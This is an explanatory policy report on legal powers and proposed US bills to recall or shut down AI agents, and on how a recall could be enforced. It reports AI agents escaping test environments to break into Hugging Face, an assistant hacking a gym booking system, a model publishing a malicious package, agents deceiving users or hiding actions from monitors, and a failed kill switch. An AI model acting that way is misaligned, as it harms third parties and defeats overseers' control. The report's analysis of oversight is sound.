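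OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the European Commission's requests for information on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Some outlets had been calling this an investigation since October, but nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had publicly confirmed only these requests, which are the first formal step.

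The Commission may also have to defend its right to take the case further. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers say the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that it won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes might show the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

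This dispute matters more for fines than for a recall. OpenAI never sold the research model that led the attack, so there is nothing to withdraw. GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale, but an EU recall would depend on what it does for customers. Cornelißen writes that in September the Commission would not even say which versions of the models are available in the EU.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The nearest American counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

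That test fits some of the agent cases well. Strangers whose systems an agent breaks into cannot avoid the harm, whereas Tassos M could have withheld access to his files. It would be harder to show that the harm outweighs the benefits, because an agent's many harmless uses count in its favour, as they do under the risk-utility test. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case against a specific practice, such as selling agents without the blocking tools that caught most of the replayed attacks. The more natural remedy would then be to add those tools rather than withdraw the agent.

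If the FTC believes a company is breaking the law, it can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, and it has obtained emergency orders against outright scams within days. Otherwise it brings a case before its own administrative judge, which can take years with appeals, or negotiates a settlement, which is how most of its technology cases end.

Several of those settlements required companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about its use of facial recognition, delete the facial-recognition models it had developed from their pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Deletion is more drastic than a recall because it is permanent. But the FTC ordered it because the companies had obtained or used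 the data improperly, not because of how the models behaved. The closest parallel among the agent incidents is the leak of ChatGPT users' images, and those users had not opted out of having their data used for training.

A case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closer to the demand for a recall, because it concerned the system's effects on people. Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers the software had wrongly matched. The FTC considered this unfair because the company had not taken reasonable precautions. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. If it later used such systems again, it would have to test and monitor them, and stop if it couldn't control the risks. That is a fixed pause followed by conditions, which is more than Marcus has specified. But the FTC brought the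 case more than three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off, too late to protect the customers staff had wrongly accused.

The agency has since become more reluctant. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that generated customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership but with the same legal authority, it cancelled the order. It found that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

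### Whether an agent is a consumer product

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles recalls in the everyday sense. It can make a company stop selling a product, notify buyers, and repair, replace or refund it. Its authority covers consumer products, which Congress defined in 1972 as "any article" made or distributed for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere.

It is unclear whether an agent used through a web browser counts as an "article" under the statute. The word suggests a physical thing, and although the agency has studied AI as a component of appliances and toys, no court seems to have settled whether software sold on its own qualifies. One could argue that Congress chose a broad word so that the law would cover new kinds of goods. Even if an agent qualifies, the statute is about the risk of death, physical injury and illness, so stolen passwords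 and deleted photographs don't count, however many people are affected.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission could have more authority over Kumma, a talking toy bear. The toy is a physical article, and one that tells a child where to find matches could plausibly get someone hurt.

When a company cooperates, the CPSC can have a recall under way within weeks. If the company contests the recall, the agency must hold a formal hearing and find a substantial product hazard before ordering it. The agency started such a case against Amazon in July 2021 over goods including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, and issued its final order in January 2025. If a product poses an imminent danger of death or severe injury, the agency can go straight to federal court.

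### State attorneys general and the new frontier laws

Every state has a consumer-protection law, usually enforced by its attorney general, and most resemble the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. California's also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of another statute can be grounds for an injunction. The state's computer-crime law may be hard to use this way when an agent breaks into a system on its own, because the main offences require someone to have acted knowingly and it is unclear who that would be.

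State attorneys general often begin with a letter. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the company five days to show what it was doing in response. Such a demand isn't legally binding, so if the company refuses, the state has to persuade a judge to order it to comply. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, normally if the state shows that it will probably win and that waiting would do harm. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were investigating the agent incidents.

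The new state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, add little to these powers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not authorise an order to withdraw a model. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

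New York's legislature similarly passed a bill in June 2025 that forbade deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 omits that ban and follows California's approach, with reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because their attorneys general supervise its nonprofit parent. When they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, one of their conditions concerned its safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. That decision belongs to the committee, not the states, but the states could presumably go to court if OpenAI overrode it.

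### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The best-known case of a regulator stopping an AI service under an existing law is Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023. On 20 March that year, a software bug exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

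The Garante relied on the EU's general data-protection law, which allows a temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for using so much of it in training, gave out false information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. The Garante acted before hearing from the company, which had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

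OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy and refunded its paying customers there. The Garante had not ordered it to take ChatGPT offline, but OpenAI did so in Italy because a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. Lutnick's order later worked in a similar way, by forbidding something the company could not separate from the rest of its service.

On 11 April the Garante published its conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI had to give clearer information, let people object to the use of their data in training, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. The service came back on 28 April.

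The Garante's handling of false statements is the most instructive part of the case for agents. OpenAI could not make the model reliably truthful, and the Garante ended the suspension without requiring it to. The regulator did require OpenAI to give people a way to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

The investigation carried on, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

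Italy would find it harder to act alone today. OpenAI had no European headquarters in 2023, so any national authority could deal with it directly. The company has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator normally takes the lead. Other national regulators can still impose emergency measures in their own countries, for three months at most.

### Other suspensions since 2025

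Authorities have used comparable powers several times since. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app that February, and downloads resumed in late April. People who already had the app could keep using it, so this was a withdrawal in the strict sense.

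Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images, and Malaysia lifted its block later that month after X added safeguards. The European Commission took the slower route of opening an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and could impose interim measures if X did not do enough, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet additional duties for ChatGPT under the same law, and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to. Those duties mostly concern illegal content and the protection of minors, so they are rather poorly suited to an agent that breaks into servers.

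The United States has also forced ordinary software off the market. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus programs, and from late September it stopped the company from updating copies already in use. This power covers only technology connected to foreign adversaries such as Russia and China, so Commerce might be able to use it against Kimi K2.7, but not against the American agents that prompted Marcus's demand.

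| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What can be stopped | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | A breach of the maker's duties or a systemic risk; a recall must be "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission, by a request backed by fines | Supply and use of a model in the EU | Requests for information only, as of early December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systems | A system that endangers people and breaks the Act | AI Office if one company makes both model and system; otherwise usually a national authority | Supply and use of an agent | No known recall of an agent |
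| EU data-protection law | Unlawful processing of personal data | National data-protection authority | Data processing, and in practice the service | ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 |
| FTC Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | FTC or a federal court | The practice; sometimes the model itself | Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid; no known order against a general-purpose agent |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | A serious risk of physical injury from an "article" | CPSC after a hearing; a court in emergencies | Sale, with repair, replacement or refund | Physical goods; no known recall of stand-alone AI software |
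| State consumer law | An unfair, deceptive or, in California, unlawful practice | A court, at the attorney general's request | The practice within the state | Demand to xAI in 2026 |
| California and New York frontier laws | A breach of duties to publish or report | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nothing; fines only | New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| US rules on foreign technology | A security risk connected to a foreign adversary | Commerce Department | Sales and updates of foreign software | Kaspersky in 2024 |
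| US export controls | A national-security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | Supply to foreign persons, and in practice to everyone | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

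## Bills in the US Congress that would create a shutdown power

Members of Congress introduced three bills between July and September 2026 that would give federal officials a direct power to stop dangerous AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before an incident if the danger is large and imminent enough. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the development of advanced models until a new department has written rules for them. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, roughly the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

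| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
| Models covered | Developed with computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| Companies covered | Those that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year | Any developer of such a model | Any developer of such a system |
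| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The bill becoming law |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Until the department has its staff and its rules |
| Heaviest penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | Dissolution of the company; 20 years in prison |

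### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider whether to require gentler steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

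The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
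- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report that Rep. Lieu's office posted on his website, describes the power as aimed at systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The definitions are much wider, because only the second requires any harm. But none covers events during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

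The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

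The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a company could lose a product indefinitely without learning what it has to fix. Marcus's proposal has the same gap.

The revenue test is ambiguous in a way the drafters could easily have fixed. A company is covered if it earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a company would not be covered for a brand-new model, which earned nothing the year before. If it means the company's advanced models in general, the large developers are all covered from the first day of a launch. The second reading makes much more sense.

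### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a much longer bill, mostly about published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. "Imminent" means present or impending.

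The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or without notice if there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must hold and decide it within 30 days, and the government must prove its case there. To continue the order, the Secretary must make a written finding that includes the supporting facts and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

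Every order must state the criteria for ending it, and describe a repair if one would remove the danger. The Secretary can act without having a repair in mind, so a developer could be left without an approved repair, as Boeing was when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria.

Unlike the others, this bill covers internal use. An order could stop a laboratory from running a model on its own servers for its own staff, even before selling it to anyone. A power limited to products would not cover the incidents in training and testing. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not rename a suspended model and sell it again.

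Section 8 would also have required Lutnick to tell Anthropic the basis for the June order against the company and the conditions for lifting it, and to send Congress a copy within three days. The 18 days without Fable 5 would have fitted within one provisional order, which Lutnick would not have had to publish while it was in force. Courts could not have reviewed that order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

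The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason. For example, the secretary could repeat Lutnick's stated reason, military-intelligence users abroad, and argue that export law still applied.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

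The third bill would restrict AI without first requiring an incident or a finding. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks or could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also impose a temporary pause on development, during which companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

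The pause would have no set end date. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that it would last until the new department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

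So the length of the pause depends on the government, not on how safe the agents are. A developer could stop its agents from hacking and still have to wait for the department to fill its posts. A president who disliked the pause could end it without making the agents any safer, by staffing the department quickly and having it write weak rules.

Models already on sale would remain available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justifies the bill with the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Customers could still use any released model involved in those incidents, and the ban on modifying and fine-tuning could make those models harder to fix. Under the pause, for example, Anthropic could not have trained its better-behaved successors to Mythos 5, though it could presumably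 still have added filters around Mythos 5 itself.

The bill might reach existing agents through its additional ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call describes as including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Many models on sale have deceived someone in a test. If the new department read the ban literally, it could remove most models from the market, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's promise. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, describes a more modest role for the agency, which would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. That is close to a recall for repair, but it would have to wait until the agency existed.

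### The case for each decision-maker

Another draft proposal in the Senate would let the federal government block unsafe models. A bill from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana would instead leave the power to shut models down with the companies.

Companies can act fastest, and they have the logs of what an agent is doing. Leaving the decision to them also prevents an administration from using a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, which is a fair worry after June. But companies' record in 2026 is poor. OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the run that later attacked Hugging Face, and the company's automatic kill switch failed in September. Companies also have a commercial reason to delay, as Bernstein described.

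Lieu's bill would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The agency's staff deal with intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, and defending networks requires different skills from judging whether a model will behave safely in the future.

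Commerce has more of that skill, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. But the department also promotes American exports, and it sent the letter to Anthropic. Obernolte and Trahan deal with this mostly through procedural rules that require written reasons, set time limits and impose a burden of proof. The decision would still not be independent, because the Secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security and could overrule that person's advice. The argument for giving the Secretary this control is that an emergency needs one official who can decide and whom Congress can blame.

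The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations as outside auditors and give them access to their records at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The government would then have a source of warnings other than the company itself, something the European Commission has lacked.

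The new department that Sanders and Casar want could hire people for this one job, and requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on makers. The government could also act quickly against a company by revoking its charter, a power similar to the one California had over Cruise. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The drawback is that the department doesn't exist yet, and the bill would stop the development of advanced models while the government builds it.

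### The Hugging Face attack under each bill

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the testing exclusion in the Kill Switch Act is the obvious obstacle to applying the bill to that breach. A second obstacle, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a research model that OpenAI had not released.

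Homeland Security would have an answer to both objections. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not one, so the test legally ended when the agents got out. The Department would also say that the research model itself need not be offered to third parties. That requirement is part of the definition of a covered company, which OpenAI meets through its products, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was on sale. OpenAI would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the evaluation was still running. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, because an official would be relying on the narrower of two readings of the exclusion to use an emergency power. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill saying that an event outside the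 test environment is not testing.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the testing would not matter, because the Secretary could restrict internal use. The incident was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the Act lists. The difficulty is that nobody has put the damage near $1 billion, but the Secretary would only have to show a risk of such damage. Agents with administrator-level access to a company that distributes software to other developers could plausibly have done far more damage than they did.

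Timing makes this harder, because the attack had been over for a week when OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July. A Secretary acting on 21 July would have had to argue that another such attack was impending, perhaps because OpenAI had not yet shown that its other test environments were secure. That argument might support a provisional order against further cyber evaluations, but it would give very little support to an order against products.

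OpenAI would at least have had to report the incident. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill requires loss of control to be reported even if no harm is shown. Its writer, who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of a test environment. The government would learn of many more incidents than it could act on.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a pause without requiring an incident to trigger it. If the pause had been in force early enough, OpenAI could not have trained its research model, assuming the training exceeded the bill's threshold. The bill as described does not clearly stop a company from testing a model it has already released, so GPT-5.6 Sol could still have been in the evaluation.

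### The gym booking under each bill

The Australian whose assistant hacked its way into a fitness class was using a finished product, not one being tested. Suppose the same thing happened to an American customer using an agent built on a covered company's model.

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to covering this case, because its loss-of-control trigger requires no minimum harm. But the case may not qualify, because the system must pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This agent pursued the goal its customer gave it, but used a method nobody intended. Homeland Security could argue that breaking into the booking system became a separate goal, or that the agent overrode its safety restrictions, which the bill gives as an example of loss of control. If the agent had also hidden the break-in from its developer's monitor, the concealment trigger would apply without either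 argument.

Even then, the order would have to be proportionate. One stolen place in a gym class might justify suspending an account or disabling a capability until the company added a check, but not shutting the model down for everyone.

The FRONTIER Act would not allow an order here because the harm is many orders of magnitude too small. The words "a single incident" also mean that the Secretary cannot add up small harms to separate customers. If an agent did $1,000 of damage in each of two million unrelated cases, the total would be $2 billion but would still not meet the catastrophic threshold. Harm from consumer products is usually spread across many small cases like this, which is why vehicle regulators count failures across a whole fleet.

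Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the customer's agent would simply keep working during the pause.

### Whether officials could order a market-wide recall

None of the three bills would clearly permit the recall Marcus wants, which covers every maker's agents at once.

A Kill Switch order goes to the company where an incident occurred. To take every covered company's agents off the market, Homeland Security would need an incident in actual use at each company. This could happen, because concealment from a monitor counts as an incident and a number of users already report deceptive agents. But each order would have to be proportionate to its own incident, so even many small incidents would lead only to small restrictions. Agents from companies below the revenue threshold would stay on sale unless they ran on a covered company's model.

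The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is better suited to recalling agents, but the conditions for using it are harder to meet. A suspension can apply to particular uses or "through particular means or channels of access", and can depend on whether specified safeguards are present. The Secretary could therefore cut a model off from browsers and terminals, leave it answering questions, and restore agent access for any developer that installed a particular set of blocking tools. This is close to what Marcus describes, but it includes a condition for ending the recall, which he leaves out. However, the Secretary would have to name each developer and model and show that each poses an imminent risk of a disaster that no agent has yet come near causing. If Congress wanted to allow a recall of agents, the simplest change would be to let the Secretary count the combined harm from many incidents, or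 to add repeated unauthorised access as a separate ground.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one that would act on the whole industry at once, but it leaves agents already on sale in customers' hands. (None of the bills would do much about copies of open-weight models that people already run on their own machines.)

### Prospects in December 2026

All three bills are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends at the start of January. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce them.

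Lieu is trying to avoid that, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill in the weeks before the new members arrive. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Republicans still control both chambers until January, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

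*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. The main dispute is over how far the FRONTIER Act should override state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would displace much of the new laws in California and New York. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which the bill would override only state laws that are less protective than its own rules, but a week later she had not released a new text. Lieu opposes any bill that would stop states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so the two shutdown powers may end up in competing packages.

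Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers of the superintelligence bill, wants a pause on advanced development to be the party's priority from the first day. Even so, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted.

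Those numbers favour the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills, which have sponsors from both parties. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind back the superintelligence bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the old Congress, and it would still need Republican votes in the new one. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take work away from them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects openings for bipartisan legislation but says its scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

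President Trump is the largest obstacle to these bills. In September he called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and he later told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, which conflicts with the approval process Sanders and Casar propose. He prefers the voluntary accord he and six technology executives signed in September, and has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

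The President's administration took Fable 5 off the market, so it evidently accepts that the government may sometimes stop a model, but it has resisted binding rules about when. The Kill Switch Act might be the easiest of the three bills for him to sign, because it would give his officials more power and let them decide whether to use it. The FRONTIER Act would be harder for him to accept, because it would make him follow its procedure too.

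## Could a recall be enforced?

An official sends a recall order to a company, but several companies usually stand between a model and the person whose agent runs on it. Suppose a small software firm rents Claude through Amazon's cloud and uses it to run a bookkeeping agent. An accountancy practice buys the agent, and a bookkeeper there lets it log in to clients' bank accounts. Everyone in this chain can switch off a different part of the agent.

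*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when it discovers after release that a model is dangerous. The developer can restrict particular users, cap how often people use the model, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. Two measures on the list cover most of what Marcus wants. One limits a model's autonomy, so that it can answer questions but not carry out tasks, and the other limits its use of tools such as web browsing. The list also includes a moratorium, which keeps a model off until an independent reviewer approves its return. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts much the same list and adds that developers need continuous logs and thresholds for acting to support these measures.

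### Who can switch off what

Anthropic has the most power to cut off access. It can refuse requests from one customer or from everyone, as it did within hours in June. Turning off only the agents is harder, because Anthropic doesn't run most of them. It can disable tools on its own servers, such as web search. But the bookkeeping agent's scaffold belongs to the software firm, and Anthropic receives only a series of requests for text from it. Developers offer a special format in which a model can output commands, and Anthropic could stop supporting it. The software firm could then keep a clumsier version of the agent working by having the model write its commands as ordinary text and programming the scaffold to pick them out.

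A developer would therefore have to recognise agents by their pattern of use, such as hundreds of requests in a row, each containing the result of the previous command. A cap on requests per hour is a crude way to do this. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer raising its hourly limit, which makes home-built agents practical because they no longer stall a few minutes into each hour. After people misuse the agents, the developer restores the lower limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. A cap low enough to make an agent useless would hardly affect someone chatting with the model, but it would also restrict a business that sends thousands of harmless single questions.

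Amazon can cut off the software firm's access to Claude. It could also close the firm's whole account, but that might take down its website and databases too. A developer that has given a partner a copy of a model's weights depends on the partner to carry out the recall, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle this with their partners beforehand.

Cloud companies also rent chips to many customers who run open-weight models, and they may be the only companies officials can contact about those models. They know how much computing each customer rents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest checking the identity of large renters, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. This would identify a company serving a large public, but not a person running one agent, which needs far fewer chips.

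The software firm has the most precise control because it owns the scaffold. It could remove the agent's access to banks but let it keep reading invoices. It can also get around an order that names only Claude most easily, by connecting the scaffold to another company's model. O'Brien and colleagues want business customers to keep a fallback ready, because a sudden shutdown can break whatever those customers have built on a model and, in some industries, lead to deaths. One option the researchers suggest is an earlier model. In a recall of agents, that would only replace one agent with another, so the fallback would have to be a person or software that cannot act on its own.

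If the software firm ignored an order, officials could act without its cooperation. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU authorities can ask third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use an AI system. They also point out that the companies that make an agent's tools, such as its connection to a bank, mostly fall outside the AI Act's categories, although an agent can do very little without tools.

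It is less clear who should decide at the accountancy practice. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's own technology chief gets to shut off an agent that is part of business software. The security specialists it quotes recommend giving each agent its own identity, sending its commands through a gateway that checks for odd behaviour, and issuing credentials that expire. A practice that has done all this can shut out its agents quickly, whichever model they use. But if the bookkeeper lent the agent her own login, the practice can't block the agent without blocking her as well.

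The bookkeeper can change the passwords herself, but a recall that relied on every user to do this would probably miss many users, as car recalls do when owners have to visit a garage. Her clients' banks could turn agents away, but recognising them is difficult in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that most don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. Notices and refunds would also have to pass down the chain, because Anthropic probably doesn't know that the bookkeeper exists.

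### What the order would cover

Any model becomes an agent when someone adds a scaffold, and a basic scaffold can be a few dozen lines of code. An official could define the recall's scope by naming models, naming products or describing a capability, such as acting on the internet without a person's approval. The table applies each definition to a coding assistant, a browser agent and a home-made script that runs on a hosted model.

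| The order covers | Coding assistant, such as Claude Code | Browser agent | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named models | Stops, unless it can run on an unlisted model | Stops, unless it can run on an unlisted model | Stops until its owner changes the line that names the model |
| Named products | Stops, but a similar tool under another name does not | Stops, but a similar tool under another name does not | Keeps working |
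| Unsupervised action on the internet | Stops, unless its maker cuts off or limits its connection | Stops, unless a person approves its actions | Stops only if the model's host detects it |

An order that names models is the clearest kind. Lutnick's letter did this, so nobody had to argue about whether a given product was Fable 5. But such an order also removes the chatbot that runs on the same model, and officials would need to add to the list with every release.

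With a list of products, officials would have to decide which ones are general-purpose. When Staufer and colleagues made that judgment for their index, they included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for programming, because it can do general tasks by writing code. They left out GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. A regulator would also have to judge products by what they can do in practice, or companies could escape a recall by changing their advertising. The European Commission takes a similar approach in draft guidelines on high-risk systems that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't take a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

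Marcus asked for the recall of open-ended agents with internet access, a category defined by capability. Staufer and colleagues offer more precise criteria that a recall could start from. Their index includes only systems that can make at least three tool calls on their own, work from a goal without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer, choose their own tools and adapt to new tasks.

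The details would still be hard to get right. A coding assistant constantly downloads other people's code, so cutting its internet connection would make it much less useful. Its maker could allow only certain sites, but the list would surely include PyPI, where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The rule would have to let the assistant download from PyPI but not publish there. For a browser agent, "unsupervised" would be hard to define. A user who has clicked "approve" forty times will probably click it again without reading, and the agent would then count as supervised even though nobody was checking its actions.

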